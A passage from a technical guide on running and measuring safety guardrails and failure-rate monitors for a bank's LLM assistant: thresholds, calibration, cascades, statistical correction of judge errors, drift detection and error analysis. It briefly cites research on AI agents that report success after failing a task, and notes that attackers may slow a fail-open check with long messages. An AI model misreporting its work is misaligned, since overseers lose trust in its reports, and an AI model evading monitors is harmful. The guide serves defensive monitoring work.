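For 48 requests, the limit is about 6%, or 6,000 of the bank's customers a day. To show that a scope detector's false-positive rate is below 0.02%, the bank would need about 15,000 permitted requests with no false alarms.

The bank's own table has the same weakness. The rate of 0.22% at a threshold of 0.9 comes from two false alarms in 900 drafts, so the guardrail could block anywhere from about 60 to 800 good drafts a day. Running it without blocking gives a better estimate, because staff can label many more of the drafts it flags.

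### What a score of 0.8 means

If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 really are failures. With calibrated scores the bank wouldn't need to compare thresholds in a table. It could calculate the probability above which blocking is cheaper than delivering:

Block if probability of failure > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If rewriting a draft costs 50p and sending an insult costs £100, the guardrail should block a draft when the probability that it is insulting exceeds 0.5 ÷ 100.5, or about 0.5%. If staff take over instead, at a cost of £3, the threshold is 2.9%. Because rewriting is so cheap, the bank should rewrite even a draft that is almost certainly fine.

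The raw scores can't be used this way. In the bank's table, moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 10 more insults a day and blocks 999 more good drafts, so only about 1% of live drafts that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are toxic. Even a detector that was perfectly calibrated on test data with many insults would be badly calibrated on live traffic with few.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting verdicts into groups, or bins, by the detector's confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

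Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin × gap between confidence and accuracy)

If a detector is 95% confident on average in one bin but right only 85% of the time, that bin has a gap of 10 points. The 13 models that Lek and colleagues tested had average calibration errors from 8.75% to 25.77% across seven test sets. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error, while WildGuard had 10.9% and the largest version of Qwen3Guard had 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and checks whether it can reconstruct them better by assuming the text is safe or by assuming it is unsafe.

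Calibration can also depend on which model wrote the replies. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), the original Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% on replies from one model to 49.4% on replies from another. The bank should therefore recheck calibration whenever it changes the model behind its assistant.

Temperature scaling is a common way to make a detector less overconfident. It divides the detector's raw output by a constant before converting it into a probability. If a raw output of 4 gives a probability of 98%, dividing it by 2 gives 88%. The order of the scores stays the same, so the detector gets no better at separating insults from good replies. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), temperature scaling reduced a fast guard model's average error from 4.3% to 1.5%, but Llama Guard's only from 31.7%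 to 29.0%.

Some detectors leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a guard model that writes out its reasoning before scoring, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

An average can also hide errors near the threshold. *CT0* (2026) found that a classifier's scores on 600 responses were accurate near 0 and 1, where most responses fell. In the middle of the range, where a threshold usually lies, the failures the classifier was meant to detect were more common than its scores implied.

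A detector with several categories may need a separate threshold for each one. Lin and colleagues use 29 categories, and in one version of their detector the thresholds for text requests range from 10% to 74%. The threshold for risky financial advice is 39% for requests and 88% for replies.

### Using several guardrails together

If the bank used five independent guardrails, each with a false-positive rate of 2%, the share of good requests stopped by at least one would be:

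1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

That is about 9,600 customers a day. If all five guardrails erred on the same requests, the total would be 2%, and if their errors never overlapped, it would be 10%. Real guardrails probably fall somewhere between.

Overlap between guardrails' errors reduces false alarms, but it also makes extra guardrails less useful because they miss the same failures. Yang (2026) measured this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a production database. Two LLM judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but combined with one of the judges it missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

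Yang converts these results into the number of independent detectors that would do equally well:

Equivalent detectors = ln(share missed by all) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

The two judges together are worth about 1.3 detectors, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. Part of the overlap between judges arises because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang estimates this share at 32% to 62%, depending on the method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests. For six of them, difficulty explained a larger share of the overlap between their failures, 71% by one method and 83% by another.

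A better score for one detector may not improve the whole system either. Yang added rules about cloud services that cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The bank should therefore choose a second detector by testing it on the failures that the first one misses. Yang's results may not hold against attackers, who can write actions that match none of the rules. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar set.

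Reports on combined guardrails sometimes leave out false alarms. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tested an assistant on 215 interactions. With only its system prompt, the assistant handled 75% of policy violations correctly. Adding content moderation, jailbreak detection and topic control raised this to 98.9% and increased the average response time from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. NVIDIA gives no false-positive rate, so the bank couldn't tell from these figures how many good requests the three guardrails would block.

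### Passing doubtful cases to a slower detector

The live version of Chen's system is a cascade that runs a simple classifier first, then a 322-million-parameter model if the classifier is less than 70% confident. In a test of 130 requests, the classifier handled 123 alone, in an average of 39 milliseconds. The other seven took 89 milliseconds each. The overall average was 42 milliseconds and the 95th percentile was 76, well within the bank's limit of 200.

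Chen also replayed 635 requests to see how the required confidence affected the results.

| Confidence required of the first stage | Sent to the second stage | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 97.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 97.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 98.9% | 0.4% |

At 0.7, the second stage removed none of the false alarms. At 0.8 it removed all six, but a third of requests had to go through both stages. *CT0* gives a formula for when a cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the slower detector:

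Share sent on < 1 − (cost of the fast stage ÷ cost of the slow stage)

In Chen's live system, the fast stage took 39 milliseconds and the slow stage about 51, including the time to pass on the request. The cascade therefore saves time only if it sends fewer than about 23% of requests to the slow stage. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, it would probably be slower than using the slow stage for everything. A cascade saves much more time if the slow stage is an LLM judge that takes several seconds.

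The operator must also choose the width of the doubtful range. Majhi and colleagues give the example of a detector with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 sends on messages that score from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, which would include most ordinary messages if the detector gives them low scores.

The share of messages sent on to the slower detector can also change with the traffic. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a guard model's confidence threshold so that the model would decide 80% of cases itself. On three new benchmarks, a version trained without the paper's calibration method decided only 34% to 42%. At those rates, the bank's slower detector would receive about 58,000 to 66,000 messages a day instead of 20,000.

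Cases sent on to a larger model can take a long time even when the average time is low. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades of small and large LLMs that grade students' work. The median time was 61% to 82% lower than with the large model alone, but the slowest 5% of decisions still took at least 8 to 14 seconds. If the bank used a judge that slow, some customers would wait longer for the check than for the reply.

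In another design, a second detector checks only the messages that the first one flags. Lin and colleagues' PGuard monitors the assistant model's internal activity as it writes, and a separate guard model reviews anything flagged. On replies to Alpaca's everyday instructions, the review cut the share blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. At the bank, that would mean 56 good replies blocked a day instead of 215, and the second model would check only those 215 and any real failures the first detector flagged. But the review can't catch anything the first detector misses. On a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), sensitivity was 95% both with and without the second stage.

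Faster reasoning models may make some cascades unnecessary. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) trained a guard model to reason through its internal states instead of writing its reasoning out. The model matched GuardReasoner's F1 and ran 12.9 times faster. If the same speedup held in the *RealGuard* tests, where GuardReasoner took 425 to 792 milliseconds per check, each check would take about 33 to 61 milliseconds.

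### What to do with a flagged message

Refusing is the quickest response to a flagged message, but it does the most harm when the detector is wrong. A customer who gets only a refusal may not know whether to rephrase the question or call the bank. The bank's note on what the assistant can do should therefore also offer to connect the customer with a member of staff.

When a draft is flagged, it is usually better to ask the model for another. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the model would rewrite about 2,000 good drafts a day for the bank. If the detector's errors on the first and second drafts were independent, only 40 customers would have both drafts blocked. But two drafts on the same subject are likely to share whatever caused the false alarm. If the detector flagged half of the second drafts, 1,000 customers would need another solution.

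Rewriting the customer's request is riskier. Lek and colleagues replaced suspicious words in flagged prompts until another guard model judged them safe, which worked for 61% of prompts. One prompt asked for "the best ways to cause the end of the world", and the rewriting turned it into a safe but different question about how to understand the concept of the universe. A bank customer whose question changed this way could get a confident answer to something they never asked.

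The assistant can handle requests with borderline scope scores by asking the customer a short question. For example, if someone writes "What should I do with my savings?", it can ask whether they want to compare savings accounts or get investment advice. To do this, the bank can set two thresholds, a moderate score at which the assistant asks a question and a high score at which it refuses.

Handing the customer to staff is often the safest choice, but staff time is limited. At a threshold of 0.5, the toxicity guardrail flags about 2,090 drafts a day. At five minutes each, these would take 174 hours, or about 25 people working seven-hour days. At 0.9, it would flag 282 drafts a day, which would take three or four people.

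The choice also affects how a detector scores in tests. One of Yang's judges flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these flags as catches or misses. An operator should count them as catches only if someone is available to review them in time.

### Checking a reply while it streams

When output is streamed, the detector has to classify unfinished text. Harmful answers are often detectable early. Of the unsafe replies that PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first 10% of the text.

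But checking repeatedly gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* ran its fast guard model, which takes 68 milliseconds per check, after every sentence. The model stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. At the bank, that rate would cut off about 28,500 harmless replies a day.

An operator can reduce such interruptions by stopping a reply only after the score has stayed high for several words. In more than 95% of the replies that one version of PGuard flagged, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 20 tokens in a row. Waiting would matter little for a long set of dangerous instructions, but a customer would read a short insult before the guardrail stopped the reply.

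The bank can avoid the problem by holding each reply until the detector has checked all of it, and most customers would hardly notice the wait. NVIDIA's test assistant produced about 100 tokens a second. At that speed, a typical 45-word answer about a fee takes 0.6 seconds to write, and a 190-word reply about a customer's death takes about 2.5 seconds.

### When the guardrail itself fails

If a guardrail crashes or takes too long, the application can "fail open" and deliver the message unchecked, or "fail closed" and hold it back. The choice depends on how harmful an unchecked message could be. During a ten-minute crash of the toxicity guardrail, the bank would handle about 700 replies, and on average fewer than one would be toxic. Holding back all 700 would do more harm than delivering them unchecked, so this guardrail should fail open. The rule that looks for other customers' account numbers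 should fail closed, because even one leak is serious and the bank can't undo it.

*HydroJEV* (2026) describes a system that takes the cautious approach to sorting alarms in water networks. Its fast first stage can dismiss an alarm as harmless, but if that stage fails, the alarm always goes to a second check. The bank could likewise send money transfers to staff whenever the automatic check fails.

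Slow checks need a rule too, because they are probably much more common than crashes. At the speeds in the *Reflex-Guard* tests, at least 1,000 replies a day would reach the bank's deadline without a verdict. A guardrail that fails open in these cases is also easier to evade, since an attacker may be able to slow the check with a very long message. The bank can limit the length of messages, fall back on a simple word list when the main detector is late, and send the unchecked replies to the overnight monitor.

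## Estimating failure rates from live traffic and detecting change

The bank's relevance judge checks 1,000 logged replies each night. Suppose it flags 50 of them, or 5%. Some of the flagged replies are fine, and the judge has missed some real failures, so the bank has to allow for both kinds of error when it estimates the true share of replies that failed to answer the customer.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

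Suppose staff have tested the judge on labelled replies and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The judge then flags 90% of the failures and 3% of everything else:

Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 2.3%. About 23 of the 1,000 replies failed. The judge caught 21 of them, missed two and wrongly flagged 29 good replies.

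Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They use "positive" to mean a correct answer, so their sensitivity is the bank's specificity and their specificity is the bank's sensitivity. In their terms, the judge passed 95% of replies and the corrected accuracy is 97.7%, so the failure rate is again 2.3%.

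With this judge, the flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below about 23% and too low when it is above that. The flagged rate also changes less than the true rate. If the true rate doubled to 4.6%, the flagged rate would rise only from 5% to 7%.

### Why rare failures are hard to count

The correction is only as good as the measurements of the judge's errors. If staff measured specificity on 200 good replies, the 97% comes from just six false alarms. The resulting 95% margin of error in the true rate is:

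1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 200) × (1 − 0.023) ÷ 0.87 = 0.027

The margin of error is 2.7 percentage points either way on an estimate of 2.3%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. Running the judge on more live replies won't reduce this margin. Staff would have to label about 5,600 good replies to bring it down to half a percentage point.

A one-point error in the measured specificity shifts the bank's estimate by 1.1 points, while the same error in sensitivity shifts it by only about 0.03 points because so few replies are failures. The allocation rule in Lee and colleagues suggests that the bank should label about ten good replies for every failure, although teams often collect mostly failures for testing a judge.

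A bank that wants to prove its failure rate is below a limit faces the same difficulty. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into a flagged rate, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the bank's limit is 3%. The judge would flag 5.6% of replies from an assistant exactly at the limit. If the judge was tested on 200 good replies and 100 failures, and the bank samples 1,000 live replies, the flagged rate must be below about 3.3% for the assistant to pass. The judge would flag 3% of a perfect assistant's replies on average, so even a perfect assistant would sometimes fail. Feng and colleagues add that their approximations can become unreliable when failures are rare or there are very few labels.

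Insults are rarer still. In the earlier example, 100 of the day's 100,000 drafts are toxic, and the guardrail flags 2,090 drafts, 90 of them correctly. Its specificity of 98% comes from 900 labelled drafts, which gives the corrected rate a margin of about one percentage point, ten times the rate itself. The bank can avoid using specificity by having staff read a random sample of flagged drafts to measure precision:

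True rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ sensitivity

If staff read 1,000 flagged drafts and find 43 insults, precision is 4.3%. This gives an estimate of about 100 insults a day, with a range of roughly 70 to 130 before allowing for uncertainty in sensitivity. But the labelled insults used to measure sensitivity may not resemble the live ones. If customers start receiving a new kind of insult that the detector never flags, the estimate won't include it.

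### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the judge's failure rate is to measure its average error directly. Suppose staff label 1,000 random replies from the month's traffic and find 24 failures, or 2.4%. The judge flagged 51 of the same replies, or 5.1%, so it overstated the rate by 2.7 points. Over the whole month, it flagged 5.0% of 30,000 replies. Subtracting 2.7 points gives an estimate of 2.3%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity.

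A tuned version adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count:

Estimate = failure rate found by staff + w × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Setting w to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the staff's labels. The best value depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with those labels. For the bank it is about 0.41, which gives an estimate of 2.4%.

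Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the untuned version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. Applying their formulas to the bank's judge, with 1,000 random labels and a very large number of judge verdicts, gives these margins:

| Method | 95% margin, percentage points |
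|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 |
| Staff labels alone | ±0.9 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.7 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge are worse than using the labels alone. When only 2.3% of replies fail, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, and correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the extra verdicts remove. The Rogan–Gladen correction would beat the labels alone only if the judge's specificity were above about 98.4%.

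A better judge doesn't always make the correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made directly from the same number of human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

The methods differ most when there are few labels and the judge is poor. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using about 40 to 50 human votes per comparison and two LLM judges. The 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they gave almost no information. Those from prediction-powered inference were 35 to 44 points wide, or 27 to 30 when tuned. Using the judge without correction was worse than any of these methods, because in several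 comparisons its narrow interval never contained the true rate.

### When the labelled sample differs from live traffic

These results assume that the labelled replies are a random sample of the traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption is often false, because people reuse a set they labelled earlier to study the judge's mistakes. In their simulations, the true rate was 50% in the traffic and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, but the Rogan–Gladen correction wasn't.

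The bank could easily make this mistake by using a labelled set of 1,000 replies that included 100 failures. The judge would flag about 117 of those replies, so its average error would appear to be 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.7. Prediction-powered inference would put the live failure rate at 3.3%, and its tuned version would give 4.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2.3%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many failures the set contains.

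Chen and colleagues leave such differences to future work, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The tuned method is the better choice if staff label a fresh random sample of live replies, but the Rogan–Gladen correction is better if they have to rely on an old labelled set or one with extra failures.

That correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on labelled and live replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail badly in comparisons between two models. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. With one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for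 each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap at 15 points.

The bank should therefore label replies from both versions when it compares an old prompt with a new one. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the divisor in the correction. It is 0.87 for the bank's judge, while for Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A judge that guessed at random would score zero. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any error in the other figures.

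*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method. It uses the human labels to calculate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the labels and verdicts while keeping both rates within those ranges. On toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9%. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

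A 9% reduction is roughly equivalent to collecting 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to collecting 40% more. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong. For a simplified version with fixed error rates, Shen and colleagues show that this bias remains however much data the operator collects, so an unrestricted estimate eventually becomes more accurate.

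### Random and targeted samples

Staff need a random sample to estimate a failure rate, but they can find more failures to fix by reading the replies most likely to be bad. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested the second approach on AI agents that report success after failing a task. When people reviewed the 10% of traces that a small classifier ranked as most suspicious, they found 72% of the false successes, compared with the roughly 10% they would find by reading a random 10% of traces.

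Half of the reviewed traces were false alarms. The overall failure rate estimated from these figures is about 7%, which differs from both the share of traces flagged (10%) and the share of flagged traces that had failed (50%). Customer complaints and thumbs-down ratings are also targeted samples, because people with a bad experience are more likely to send them.

The bank can combine both kinds of sample if it records how likely each reply was to be chosen. Suppose the judge flags 1,500 of the month's 30,000 sampled replies, and staff read 300 of the flagged replies and 300 of the unflagged ones.

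| Group | Replies in group | Replies read | Failures found | Replies that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 300 | 124 | 5 |
| Unflagged | 28,500 | 300 | 1 | 95 |

The unweighted failure rate is 125 out of 600, or 21%. Weighting the failures gives (124 × 5 + 1 × 95) ÷ 30,000, or 2.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest similar weighting for prediction-powered inference when some replies are more likely to be labelled than others.

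The estimate depends heavily on the single failure found in the unflagged group. It would be 2.1% if staff had missed that failure and 2.7% if they had found one more. The bank should therefore read more of the unflagged replies than seems worthwhile. If staff read none, no weighting can account for the failures that the judge misses.

Even a random sample can be less informative than its size suggests. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should treat LLM interactions as connected sequences, because each exchange can affect the next. If one customer asks the same question 20 times and gets the same bad answer, the bank has learned about only one problem. The bank can limit this repetition by sampling customers first and then choosing one exchange from each.

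### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Once the bank has a normal rate, it needs to notice when the rate changes. If it compares each night's flag rate with the usual 5% and raises an alarm whenever the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, it will get a false alarm on about one night in 20, even if nothing changes. Over 30 nights, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%.

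Testing more often raises the risk of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a standard significance test on a judge's scores after every new observation. When nothing had changed, the test still raised an alarm in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another. In runs with a real change, some of the alarms came before the change.

Li replaces this test with one that remains valid however often anyone looks at it. It works like a series of fair bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each reply that the judge will flag it. A flag multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a reply without one multiplies it by about 0.979. If the flagged rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

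0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 ≈ 1

The gambler therefore can't expect to make money unless the rate has risen. By Ville's inequality, a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. The bank can therefore check the total after every reply and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If the flagged rate rose to 7%, the gambler would typically reach £20 after about 800 replies, less than one night's sample. But fixed bets lose money when the rate hasn't changed. An ordinary night with 50 flags would turn the £1 into about 3p, and the gambler would have to win that back before a later change could raise an alarm. Li therefore sets the size of each bet from earlier results, so that the bets stay small or at zero until there is some sign of a change.

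On the first dataset, this method raised false alarms in 3% of runs and detected 97% of real changes in the judge. Page–Hinkley, an older change-detection method, also raised few false alarms, but it detected the subtlest change in only 8% of runs.

The guarantee holds only if the normal rate is right. If the bank estimated its 5% from a single night, the real rate could easily be 6%, and the gambler would slowly get rich even if the failure rate hadn't changed. The bank should estimate the rate from several weeks of data and bet only against rates somewhat above it.

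A company-wide figure can also miss a problem in one topic. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, but monitoring each topic separately did. The bank would need a higher alarm level for each topic to keep the total number of false alarms the same. With 20 topics, each gambler would have to reach £400 instead of £20.

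### Monitoring a single conversation

The same problem of repeated checks arises within one conversation when a detector scores every turn. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared betting-based tests with a simple threshold. They took the lowest safety score in each output labelled safe and set the threshold so that few of these lowest scores would fall below it. This accounts for repeated checks because an alarm at any step counts.

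The simple method performed about as well as the more complicated ones and raised its alarms earlier. On math problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, though the betting-based tests caught more of them overall. The quality of the safety scores mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset using a detector trained for the task, but less than 80% in another using Llama Guard.

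The bank could use such a threshold to decide when to pass a deteriorating conversation to staff. It couldn't use the method in the same way for its overall failure rate, because it has thousands of finished conversations on which to calibrate a threshold but only one, ongoing history of live traffic.

### Finding out what changed

The bank can't tell from an alarm what went wrong. Xie lists several things that can change after launch, including the users and their requests, the model, the documents it searches, its tools and its rules for refusing, and the judge can change too.

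The bank can narrow down the cause with two fixed sets. The current judge rescores a control set of old replies with human labels, like the toxicity detector's control set. Developers also send the 500 saved customer messages through the live application again to get new replies.

| Judge's scores on old replies | Failure rate on saved messages | Most likely cause of a higher live rate |
|---|---|---|
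| Changed | Can't tell yet | The judge |
| Same | Higher | The model, prompt, tools or documents |
| Same | Same | Different customers or requests |

If the saved messages produce more failures, the developers run them again with the old prompt. If the failures disappear, the new prompt is the likely cause. Otherwise, the developers try the old model if the supplier still offers it, then check the tools and documents.

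One run of the 500 messages isn't enough to detect a moderate change. If the true failure rate doubled from 2.3% to 4.6%, the judge would flag about 35 replies instead of 25, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The developers should therefore send each message several times and compare the results message by message.

Li tested how many old replies the bank would need to detect a change in the judge. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, its average scores on five criteria shifted by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled items in the bank and one rescored for every five live items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the first dataset. With 50 labelled items and one rescored for every 20 live items, it detected the change in 7% of runs. The higher rate would mean rescoring 200 old replies from the bank each night.

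A stricter judge is more dangerous because it makes the assistant look worse. After an alarm about the assistant, Li's software checks whether the scores on old items change too during a waiting period. If they do, it attributes the alarm to the judge. In tests with a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs when it waited for up to 300 live items. When it waited for 50, it wrongly attributed the alarm to the assistant in 29 of 120 runs.

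In half of those 120 runs the assistant had also become worse, but the software was designed to attribute the problem to the judge even then. The bank should therefore fix or recalibrate the judge first and then check the assistant again. Xie warns that an operator may have to rebuild its calibration after a change. For the bank, this means measuring sensitivity and specificity again before correcting any new rates.

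### Anthropic's degraded Claude responses

Replaying saved messages works only if they follow the same path as live ones. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company's tests missed these faults for weeks.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the systems distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

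Two more faults appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, users' reports seemed contradictory.

Anthropic was running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

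The bank's monitor might have missed the first fault too. Suppose 0.8% of its replies came from the wrong servers and half of those failed. The judge's flagged rate would rise from 5.0% to about 5.3%, well within normal nightly variation. Even with bets of the ideal size, the gambler would typically need nearly four weeks to reach £20. If 16% had come from the wrong servers, the flagged rate would be almost 12%, and the alarm would come on the first night.

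The bank could find the smaller problem much sooner by recording which server produced each reply. A week's samples would contain about 56 replies from the affected servers, and the judge would flag about 26 of them instead of the usual three. Staff might not think to compare servers, so the software should routinely compare the share of replies flagged by server, model version and prompt version, and correct for the number of comparisons.

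Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters, and promised better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. The bank can send its saved messages through the same servers as its customers' messages, using many separate sessions so that the saved messages don't all reach the same server. It should also mark every change to its prompt, model or infrastructure on the chart of failure rates, including routine changes that nobody expects to affect the replies.

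## Finding repeated edge-case failures and testing the fix

A petrol station doesn't know in advance how much fuel a customer will buy, so it reserves a larger sum on the card, say £100, and later collects only the price of the fuel. Suppose 200 of the bank's 100,000 daily conversations (0.2%) are about a reserved sum, and in 80% of those the assistant calls the reserved sum a completed payment and explains how to dispute it. That makes 160 failures a day, and staff have to close the resulting needless disputes.

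These failures add only 0.16 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If that rate is about 2%, the standard error of a nightly sample of 1,000 is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0044

That is 0.44 points, nearly three times the 0.16 points that the edge case contributes. The bank would need about 29,000 replies, a month of samples, for even a 50% chance of detecting a rise that small. If the assistant has made this mistake since launch, the baseline already includes it and there is no rise to detect.

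But a month's samples contain about 48 of these failures, among roughly 600 others. Someone who read the failures and sorted them by kind, which engineers call error analysis, would probably notice the pattern.

### Reading traces before defining categories

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend starting with representative traces. A person reads each trace and writes a free-form note about what went wrong, a step known as open coding. People group the notes into categories only after this step. Husain and Shankar prefer to give one person the final say on the labels.

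The bank collects traces that its detectors flagged, conversations behind complaints, and cases where staff corrected the assistant. It adds some random unflagged traces to catch failures that nobody has noticed. A specific note on a failure, such as "Told the customer to dispute a reserved sum; the lookup showed it was pending," is more useful for finding similar cases than one that says only "wrong answer."

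In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) warns against writing grading criteria before looking at any data. The bank did start with a list of possible harms, because it needed one to choose guardrails before launch, but nobody thought to include reserved sums.

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, suggest starting with 100 varied traces, with the developer personally labelling at least the first 30. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair code, stopped labelling when two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new labels. This rule can still miss uncommon failures, because a type of failure that makes up 1% of the traces has a 37% chance of being absent from any 100 of them.

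An LLM can help with the grouping. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) suggests asking one to propose groups after a person has labelled 30 to 50 traces. It also warns that an LLM might file repeated complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", so the team never realises that slow replies are common. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of how models read text in images, also used an LLM for the initial labelling. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,000 errors and produced 415 initial labels, too many to act on. People reviewed every change it proposed and did the final grouping.

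### How criteria change during grading

Labels can change meaning while people are applying them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners use a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. Most graded an LLM's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

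Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that more time would end it, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. The study was small, and each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show how much people's criteria change over months of work.

Some drift is useful because it means people are learning what they care about. But staff who read hundreds of replies may also come to accept a fault because it is common. The bank therefore records each change to a definition and the reason, and relabels earlier traces under the new wording. Otherwise, a group might seem to shrink only because staff had become more lenient.

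### Grouping failures by cause

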